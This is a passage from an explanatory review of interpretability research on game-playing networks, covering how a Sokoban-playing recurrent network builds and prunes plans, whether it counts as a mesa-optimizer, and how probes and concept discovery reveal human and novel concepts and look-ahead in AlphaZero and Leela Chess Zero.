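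The evidence from Heist is also narrow, as the author says. It comes from one game and one small architecture, and mostly from one of the 60 checkpoints saved during training. The gating pattern appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels drifted during training. Training the same five-layer network on the cheese maze would show whether dedicated channels appear when there is only one goal. Training it on a version of Heist with a different key order in each level would show whether goals share channels only when the key order is fixed.

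## Sokoban: how the network builds and prunes a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on this game represents its own moves about 50 steps before it makes them. Their probes could show that the network had a plan, but not how it formed one. Four of the same researchers then studied the network's weights to find out. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm by which the network grows paths from both ends and erases the ones that run into obstacles.

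The network is a DRC, a recurrent convolutional design whose three layers run three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network has 1.28 million weights and learned from reward alone on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board. The researchers call their account of it partial.

### Arrows on the warehouse floor

Each layer has 32 channels, 96 in all, and every channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Many of these maps, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, work like arrows painted on the warehouse floor. In a box-right channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square, so high numbers on three squares in a row store three pushes to the right. The network doesn't need a separate ordered list of moves, because each push puts the box on the square with the next arrow.

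This scheme would fail if boxes had to leave the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by using short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the agent is going to push a box right from some square and later push a box down from the same square. At first, the short-term channels hold "right" and the long-term channels hold "down". The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the push to the right, the suppression stops and the long-term channel can pass "down" to the short-term one.

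The maps are harder to read than those of the CoinRun agent because most are shifted a square or two from the board, and some channels mark the push with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one. The researchers tried shifts of up to two squares in each direction and, for each channel, kept the one that made it easiest to predict from the board and the agent's later moves. They then sorted the channels into groups.

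| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction |
| Agent moves | 10 | Squares from which the agent will step in a given direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entities | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
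| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels.

Part of the evidence for the labels comes from a linear regression. The researchers predicted each channel's activations from five facts about the present board, such as where the targets are, and twelve facts about future moves. For the box-move channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, but only 0.21 when they used the board facts alone, so these channels depend on what the agent is going to do. For the entity channels, the correlations were 0.77 with all the facts and 0.71 with the board facts alone, as one would expect of channels that mostly mark targets.

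Some of the unlabeled channels probably carry parts of the plan in a form that nobody has described. Their average correlation, too, rises when the regression includes future moves, from 0.16 to 0.40, which is not far below the 0.48 of the combined-path channels. The researchers, however, say that the unlabeled channels have no clear meaning and are not very useful.

The plan is partly readable but also quite entangled. Six channels mark downward pushes of a box, and 29 mix several directions. One channel in the second layer responds to boxes, walls and possible paths to the targets, with different signs and strengths. The researchers give two reasons for having several channels per direction. First, the network needs to store near and distant moves separately. Second, copies in different layers speed up planning. A 3-by-3 kernel can move information only one square at a time, but with these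 copies a path can grow several squares before each move.

### How a path starts and grows

The network sees the board as a picture with one coloured pixel per square: green for the agent, brown for boxes and red for targets. The encoder, which takes in this picture, consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear step, so the researchers could merge its kernels with the kernel that passes its output on to a channel:

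$$W_{\text{combined}} = W_{\text{channel}} * W_{2} * W_{1}$$

Here * stands for convolution. The result is a single 9-by-9 kernel that acts directly on the board's colours, so one can see which coloured squares activate a channel.

These kernels start the paths with short pieces that lead away from the boxes and back from the targets. In a box-right channel, a box activates the squares to its right, because a box moving right will pass over them. A target activates the squares to its left, because a box moving right would come from there.

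The recurrent kernels between path channels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the pieces. Linear kernels continue a path in the same direction, so that "right" on one square produces "right" on the next. One set of linear kernels works forwards from the boxes and another works backwards from the targets. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "down" to "right", so that the path bends. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

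Unless something stopped it, a kernel that always adds one more square would extend the path through walls and past the target. A breakdown of the contributions to one box-right channel showed that the extension kernels did spill over onto the squares of the box and the target, but negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancelled this out.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels part of a learned transition model, which in a planning program gives the result of each action. The kernels contain one piece of this knowledge, that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Nobody programmed this rule into the network or trained the network to predict the next frame.

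### A worked example

Suppose a board's rows are numbered from the top and its columns from the left. A box is at row 1, column 1, written (1, 1). Its target is two squares down and two right, at (3, 3), and there are no walls nearby. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. It could also zigzag, but the stronger linear kernels favour the two routes with a single turn.

The timing below is simplified and the numbers are made up. In the real network, the encoder's kernels reach several squares and three layers run within each tick, so the steps overlap.

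In tick 1, the encoder's kernels start one path at the box and another at the target. They activate "down" and "right" on (1, 1) at the box, and "right" on (3, 2) and "down" on (2, 3) next to the target. A box on either of the squares next to the target is one push away from it.

In **tick 2**, the linear kernels lengthen all four pieces. "Down" spreads forwards from the box to (2, 1), and "right" spreads forwards to (1, 2). "Right" spreads backwards from the target to (3, 1), and "down" spreads backwards to (1, 3). Both routes are now complete. The arrows on the first route point down at (1, 1) and (2, 1), then right at (3, 1) and (3, 2). Those on the second point right at (1, 1) and (1, 2), then down at (1, 3) and (2, 3).

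**Tick 3 onwards.** The turn kernels strengthen the corners. "Down" at (2, 1) would bring the box to (3, 1), so it supports "right" there, and that "right" supports it in return. Meanwhile, the box's own square has two arrows, and the box can't go both ways. Kernels between the short-term channels make different directions on the same square suppress each other. Let d be the strength of "down" at (1, 1) and r the strength of "right", and suppose that at every tick each one doubles and loses the other's strength, within limits of 0 and 1:

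$$d' = 2d - r, \qquad r' = 2r - d$$

The difference between them then triples at each tick until one reaches a limit. If "down" happens to start slightly ahead, the competition goes like this:

| After tick | "Down" at the box | "Right" at the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When "right" loses at the box, the rest of that route also weakens, because the same forward kernels that extended the route now pass on suppression instead of support.

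One test of this mechanism used a level with two equally good routes. Both had similar activations at first, and the slightly stronger one became dominant within a couple of moves. Setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero left both routes active. This is good evidence that the network uses those kernels to choose between routes, although the test used only a single level built for the purpose.

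The long-term channels don't take part in the competition. If they did, a different, earlier push from the same square could erase a push planned for much later.

### Erasing dead ends

If a wall on (3, 2) blocks the down-first route, the path from the box still goes down twice and turns right at (3, 1), but the wall puts a negative value in the box-right channel at (3, 2). The backward kernels, which normally spread a path from the target towards the box, now spread this negative value, first to "right" at (3, 1) and then through the corner to "down" at (2, 1) and (1, 1). This weakens "down" at the box, so "right" wins even if it started weaker.

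Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. A textbook search program backtracks by returning to a saved junction and trying the next branch. This network has no saved junctions, but the alternatives are already on the map where the paths split, and the negative value changes their relative strengths.

The researchers followed the process on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the linear kernels are stronger, then met a wall, turned and met another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened that branch. The other branch then grew from the junction until it joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers replaced the negative values near the second wall with positive ones of the same size, the network joined the two paths through the wall.

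They repeated this intervention on moments from 512 levels when a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. They counted the intervention as successful if making the neighbour positive prevented the drop. It succeeded in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from the competition between directions and from rules of thumb for avoiding stuck boxes, and they expect that filtering out those cases would raise it. That seems likely, but until someone tests it, the evidence for backtracking is much stronger for moves that are still far off.

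### From the plan to the next move

The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so its path differs from the box's. The agent-move channels copy the box plan with a shift. For example, one agent-down channel moves a box-down channel's activity one square up, to where the agent will stand. The agent-move channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's current position to where it starts pushing.

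The network then reduces the plan to a single action. Four of the next-action channels, one per direction, mark the planned move on the agent's own square. In the worked example, once the agent is above the box, the "down" channel would be high on that square and the others low. The network takes the maximum of each channel and spreads it across the whole of another channel, so that four channels end up almost uniformly high or low. The final dense layers compute the action from these four channels.

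After the move, the next picture shows the agent and perhaps a box in new places. The encoder's kernels contribute to the path channels with the opposite sign at the new positions, which deletes the move the agent just made. The rest of the plan stays in the hidden state, the activations that the network carries from one tick to the next, so the agent doesn't have to plan from scratch after every step.

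### Testing the channel labels

If the path channels store the plan, the agent should do badly when they can't carry it from one move to the next. To test this, the researchers restricted the memory of chosen groups of channels to a single step and measured how much the agent's solve rate fell on medium-difficulty levels.

| Channels with restricted memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
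| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Selecting path channels at random controls for group size, since there are more path channels than other channels. With 37 channels in each group, restricting path channels does about four times as much damage as restricting the others. The 10.5% drop from restricting the other channels shows that they also keep some useful information between moves.

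This tests memory, so it can't show that the other channels are unimportant. An entity channel can detect the targets again from each new picture, and the next-action channels have to change with every move, so neither kind should need much memory. When the researchers ablated one entity channel, the agent's behaviour changed on 18 of 20 levels, so that channel seems to matter a great deal.

A second test more closely resembles the maze experiment in which researchers wrote false peaks into the agent's cheese channels. If a box-right channel represents what its label suggests, changing its arrows should change where the box goes. The researchers edited the channels and compared the results with edits based on the 2024 probes. For box moves, the channel edits worked 86.3% of the time and the probe edits 82.5%. For agent moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

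The result for box moves is strong evidence that the labels are readable, although it improves only a little on the probes. The advantage over the probes is much larger for agent moves, perhaps because probes can pick up information that the network doesn't use. Still, almost half of the channel edits to agent moves failed, possibly because the agent-move channels keep copying from the box-move channels, so the original plan may overwrite an edit that changes only the copy.

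### Stretching the plan to larger boards

The account also led to a repair. The network can solve some levels larger than the 10-by-10 boards it trained on, but it fails on others that look simple to a person. For example, it can solve a level with long zigzag alleys up to 15 by 15, but no larger. It can solve the level from the backtracking study at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

This happens because the activation in the path channels weakens a little with each extension. On the largest board, the path had faded out after 10 to 15 squares. This suggests that stronger kernels would let the path grow further. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level at 40 by 40. In their illustration of the larger level with a factor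 of 1.4, the path got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

The repair is impressive because the researchers found the fault by examining the network's internals and fixed it without further training. It is also imprecise, because it strengthens unlabelled channels along with the labelled ones. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. If planning depended only on those kernels, one would expect this narrower change to work at least as well, so planning probably depends on other parts of the network too.

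The network's final dense layers fit only a 10-by-10 board, so for all results on larger boards the researchers replaced them with a small probe that predicts the action from the last remaining layer. The probe agrees with the original layers 77.9% of the time, so some failures on large boards could come from the replacement. The fading of the path, however, is visible in the layers before the probe.

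### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The researchers drew bolder conclusions in the preprint than in the abstract of the 2026 version. They treated the activations of the path channels as analogous to a value function and presented the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Safety researchers worry that such a system could search effectively for ways to reach a misgeneralized goal.

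The published abstract mentions neither a value function nor a mesa-optimizer. It still includes backtracking, but refers to "part of" a transition model and calls the algorithm "planning-like". In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the conference slides for the paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but they now describe the value function as "sort of a value function".

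The activations act only partly like a value function. They pass negative information back from dead ends and determine which path the network keeps. But each step in Sokoban carries a 0.1 penalty, so a true value function would assign a lower value to the longer of two paths that both solve the level.

The researchers tested this with two routes to a target, one of length 13 and the other of length 7. They wrote most of each path into the hidden state in advance, leaving two squares to fill in each. The network chose the longer path, even though its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by at least 0.6, at 0.1 per step. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to choose a path that connects early and strongly, whatever its length. In ordinary play, this usually gives the same result as choosing the shorter path,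 because paths grow at a limited speed and shorter ones tend to connect first.

This also matters for the claim about mesa-optimizers. The slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network holds several paths at once, and the experiments with walls and competing routes show that it discards some. It is less clear that it picks the best. Keeping the path that connects first is a criterion of a kind, but it is part of how the search works and doesn't compare the outcomes of finished plans.

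*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network from an earlier project at FAR AI, the research organisation behind this work. The network marks a junction as negative if all the branches beyond it are negative, and as positive if one is positive. The author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but thinks it is not very useful for studying more capable ones, because it can pursue only a narrow range of goals.

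The Sokoban network does more than that, since it has to handle several boxes and plan the agent's own walking. Its goal is still largely built into the encoder's kernels, which start backward paths at red pixels, and the experiments don't show that it could plan for a different goal. The evidence supports the term "mesa-optimizer" well if it means only a trained network that searches for a route to a goal, but not if it means a system that evaluates outcomes by a general objective of its own. The researchers found only one gap between the learned preference and the training reward, the indifference to length, and they consider it benign.

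The preprint also says that the network implements "familiar mechanisms in alien ways". The published abstract mentions only the familiarity, saying that the algorithm can be understood "in more familiar terms". Searching from both ends and abandoning dead ends are familiar to programmers. The storage is odd because a single number on a square both records a push and shows how well it compares with the alternatives. The network also updates every square at once. A person planning a Sokoban level doesn't think like this, but computers often find paths by spreading values across a grid. The implementation is therefore unfamiliar to a player, but the concepts are not alien in the sense used here.

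### What is still unexplained

The preprint studied a single trained network. Its authors were fairly confident that others of the same design would learn the same algorithm, but said they couldn't prove it. They have since checked four more training runs, which addresses the worry that the algorithm was a quirk of one random start. A different architecture, such as a transformer, might still learn to do something quite different in Sokoban, because convolution makes it easy to grow a path square by square.

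Even within this network, the simple description of the extension kernels is an idealisation that fits their average. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that connect one box-down channel to another, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The contribution of the irregular kernels is unknown.

The account also doesn't explain some of the agent's behaviour. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels explain the route of each box, but not how the network decides when to switch. At other times, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle makes the network choose a different plan, for no reason related to finding a good solution.

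The researchers also haven't established how the network computes its value output. They guess that it counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the value would depend on the length of the remaining plan, even though the choice between paths does not. The CoinRun agent's critic and actor had similarly learned different things.

Finally, the analysis took a great deal of manual work. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, network pruning and an automated method for finding circuits, but report that none worked well here. They described the channels one by one instead, and some of their descriptions are still guesses marked "unclear".

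## Chess networks trained by self-play: human concepts and new ones

Like the agents in the earlier sections, the strongest chess networks learn without seeing any human play, but they are much larger. Each of the 20 main layers in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, has 256 channels, while the whole CoinRun network has 144. Unlike the smaller games, chess has been studied for centuries by people who recorded their games, named the ideas behind good moves, and eventually wrote many of those ideas into chess programs as formulas. Researchers can therefore test a network for a long list of human concepts and ask expert players to study whatever isn't on the list.

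### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program, Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search explores possible continuations, starting with high-probability moves, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Moves that lead to good positions get more visits. During training, AlphaZero plays both sides of each game, with 800 simulations per move. The network then trains to match the search's visit counts and to predict the final result. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the search visits them 600, 150 and 50 times. Training pushes the probabilities towards 75%, 19% and 6%. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

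The policy learns by copying the output of its own search. People supply the rules of chess and the search procedure, and the only reward is the result of the game.

### Which human concepts appear, and when

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested AlphaZero's network, without its search, for human concepts. They took some of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written formula for evaluating positions has separate parts for material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety, mobility, threats and space. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

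For each concept, they trained a linear probe on every layer at many stages of training, using 100,000 positions from human games. If z is the layer's activations in a position and c is the concept's value there, the probe for a numerical concept minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 other positions by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

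Each of these concepts is a function of the board, so the input already contains the information. A probe can only show whether the network has made it easy to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared the trained layers with the raw input and an untrained network, where most of the probes did badly.

After training, many of the probes did well. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in an earlier and longer version of the paper, report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from about the tenth layer on. It was also easy to read from the network whether a player was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or faced checkmate on the next move. A second training run gave similar results.

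Many of these concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, out of a million, and then improved quickly. To see which ones mattered for evaluating positions, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value output from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w\cdot c + b)$$

Material and space were the first concepts to receive weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially after about 32,000 steps. After about 128,000 steps, a separate regression on piece counts alone gave relative piece values close to those beginners learn.

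Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar conclusion from the games. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he noticed was in king safety.

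The order in which AlphaZero learned its openings was less like human history. At the start of training, it gave roughly equal probability to all 20 legal first moves, an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. By the end, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits. In recorded human games, first moves became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. It rose to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human records come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include the start of its training.

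In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two runs strongly preferred the other reply. A strong preference in a single network may therefore result from its random start rather than from an insight that people have missed.

### Where the probes failed

Some concepts remained hard to read from the network's activations, and a few had scores near zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues found that these mostly concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The probes may be partly responsible, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can't use many activations at once.

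The same problem could affect a concept that the network represents well. Suppose one channel is positive at the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. The channel has a cell for each of the 64 squares, but a sparse probe might keep only the cells where queens are most often captured. It would then miss captures on other squares, even though a simple label would describe the whole channel.

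By contrast, as training went on, Stockfish's measures of threats and of material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read in later layers. The network may use them in intermediate calculations and then discard them, or it may re-encode them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Low probe scores may also arise because AlphaZero weighs threats differently from Stockfish, whose formula includes its developers' judgment of how serious each threat is.

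The probe for Stockfish's total score erred most in White's favour in positions where White could take Black's queen. Stockfish doesn't need to include that capture in its formula, because its search automatically looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network benefits from anticipating the capture. McGrath and colleagues took these errors, along with the finding that threats of checkmate could be read from the network, as evidence of a minimal form of look-ahead.

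They also decomposed the activations into recurring combinations, as Hilton's group had for CoinRun, but most of the combinations in AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained. Since the scores for most human concepts level off or fall after the early layers, the probes reveal little about what the later half of the network does. The network clearly represents human concepts, but nobody knows what share of its knowledge they make up.

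McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the usual limits of probes, including that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the concept. Their experiments include no interventions. They point out that intervening on the board is hard because chess concepts depend on each other. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly would avoid this, but could produce activations that never occur in play.

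Some concepts are also stronger evidence than others that a network resembles people. A network could hardly play well without representing whether a player is in check, which follows from the rules, or who is winning, which any strong player has to estimate. King safety and mobility are better evidence, because people chose to summarise positions in those terms and could have chosen others. But a network that evaluates positions well might correlate with these measures simply because they are good ones.

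### Searching for concepts that human games lack

Searching for known concepts can't reveal new ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore started from AlphaZero's choices and looked for directions in its activations that could explain them. They used positions from its games where two late versions of the network, one somewhat stronger, preferred different moves.

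In each position, the search explores several continuations. The researchers compared the line AlphaZero preferred with a line it rejected, and looked for a vector v that scores higher along the preferred line. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, the problem is

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t$$

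Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 2) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) qualifies because the preferred line scores higher at both steps, with 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step, where the preferred line scores 1 and the rejected line scores 2. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as printed, so the working version presumably requires some margin between the two lines' scores.

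Because there are thousands of activations and few constraints, many vectors will fit any one position, and most may mean nothing in other positions. The researchers added constraints by using several rejected lines that branch off at different points, then filtered the vectors for teachability and novelty.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions where the vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they chose the latest version whose top-ranked move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, the student improved much more when trained on the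 concept's positions. In 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that takes 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmaster games. The researchers ran both sets through the network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the activations had a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. The board positions had almost the same rank in both sets, so the difference doesn't come simply from more varied inputs.

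They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions of each set. If uʰ are the directions from human games and uᵃ those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.05. A vector passed if its score was positive for every k tested.

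This comparison is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games would probably reconstruct them slightly better even if the ideas were familiar. The comparison also involves only AlphaZero's representation of positions that grandmasters reached, so it can't detect an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play.

### What the filters leave

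Choosing a student that had not already learned the concept removed 97.6% of the vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, these steps would leave about 17 of every 1,000 vectors.

The researchers selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so people's success in learning a few of them doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable. The method would probably discard any concept too strange to learn from examples. But the high rejection rate isn't evidence that the rejected concepts were strange, because many of the rejected vectors may have represented concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned, or may have been specific to a single position.

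The student also shares AlphaZero's architecture and much of its training. An idea that is easy for the student might be hard for a person, and vice versa.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, reports an intervention on vectors for known strategic themes. Strengthening a vector in the network's activations made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on the matching theme, especially when the vector had scored well on held-out positions. This supports the general method, but Schut and colleagues did not publish a test of whether the newly discovered vectors cause AlphaZero's moves, so those vectors still lack the causal evidence needed to show that a feature is alien.

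### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report these scores, without saying whose they are:

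| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, an average of 0.85 implies a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3. If it were 0.3, the improvement would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. They call the study a proof of concept.

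A larger problem is the lack of a control group. The student network had also practised on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster did. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might look for less natural moves in general and score better without having learned any particular concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players at this level, who already search for such moves. Kramnik, at least, already knew AlphaZero's style from studying its play for the earlier paper.

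The examples suggest what the new concepts may be like. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to a square where a black pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen directly. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, this makes it worthwhile to give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

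Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination surprised the grandmasters, who called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe the concept only loosely, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to serve a long-term plan.

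These findings are the strongest evidence of unfamiliar knowledge in any agent discussed so far, because experts had the chance to recognise the ideas and often could not find the moves. But the examples seem to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and they are not completely outside human understanding. Even without names for the concepts, the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's move almost half the time after seeing examples.

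Some of the difference may come from how AlphaZero is trained. Its reward doesn't depend on how quickly it wins, so training doesn't penalize slow plans. It also trains against an opponent as strong as itself. A person with limited time and energy may simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake, or complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Schut and colleagues suggest that these differences, along with people's habit of following general principles, may explain why AlphaZero's choices look strange.

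### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Neither AlphaZero study traced how the network finds its moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) goes further, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. It studies the engine's policy network without the search, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network, in a single pass from the position to the move. Even without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

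This version of Leela is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads move information between squares using a weight for each pair of squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations of the squares involved.

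They tested this on chess puzzles with a single winning first move. In one, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn (the second), and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4 (the third). If the network looks ahead, it should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They did this to isolate what Leela computes beyond simple rules of thumb.

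In the main experiment, a form of resampling, the researchers ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, replacing the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, replacing the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

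The square with the largest effect also changed with depth. It was the altered square in early layers, the landing square of the third move in middle layers, and the landing square of the first move in late layers. One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and the weight for this pair was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight changed the log odds by less than 1.5, so this head can't be the whole mechanism.

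Other heads are easier to recognise. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 whose weights follow the knight's move, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. They propose that the network uses these heads partly to compute what a piece could do after a future move. The heads match how the pieces move, which is among the first things a beginner learns, although nobody designed separate parts of the network for different pieces.

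A simple probe predicted the best third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. The interventions suggest that Leela also uses this information. The Sokoban network similarly represents its later moves in advance, but Leela has to account for an opponent's reply, and does so without a hidden state carried over from earlier moves.

### How far the look-ahead claim goes

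Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They chose difficult puzzles where this was likely, and their selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply is to the square where the first piece landed, usually to capture it, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The results were weaker when the reply went to a different square, so Leela may have some mechanisms specific to sacrifices.

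These experiments show that information about a later move affects Leela's choice of the first one. This is evidence that Leela looks ahead along one good line, but not that it searches by generating several lines and picking the best. It is also unclear why the square of the opponent's reply isn't similarly important, although the researchers suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

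*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on the same version of Leela, which Jenner and colleagues had adapted to take only the current position as input, without the preceding ones. This change makes it easier to create altered positions for patching. Because both studies use the same network, they can't show whether networks with a different architecture or training run look ahead in the same way.

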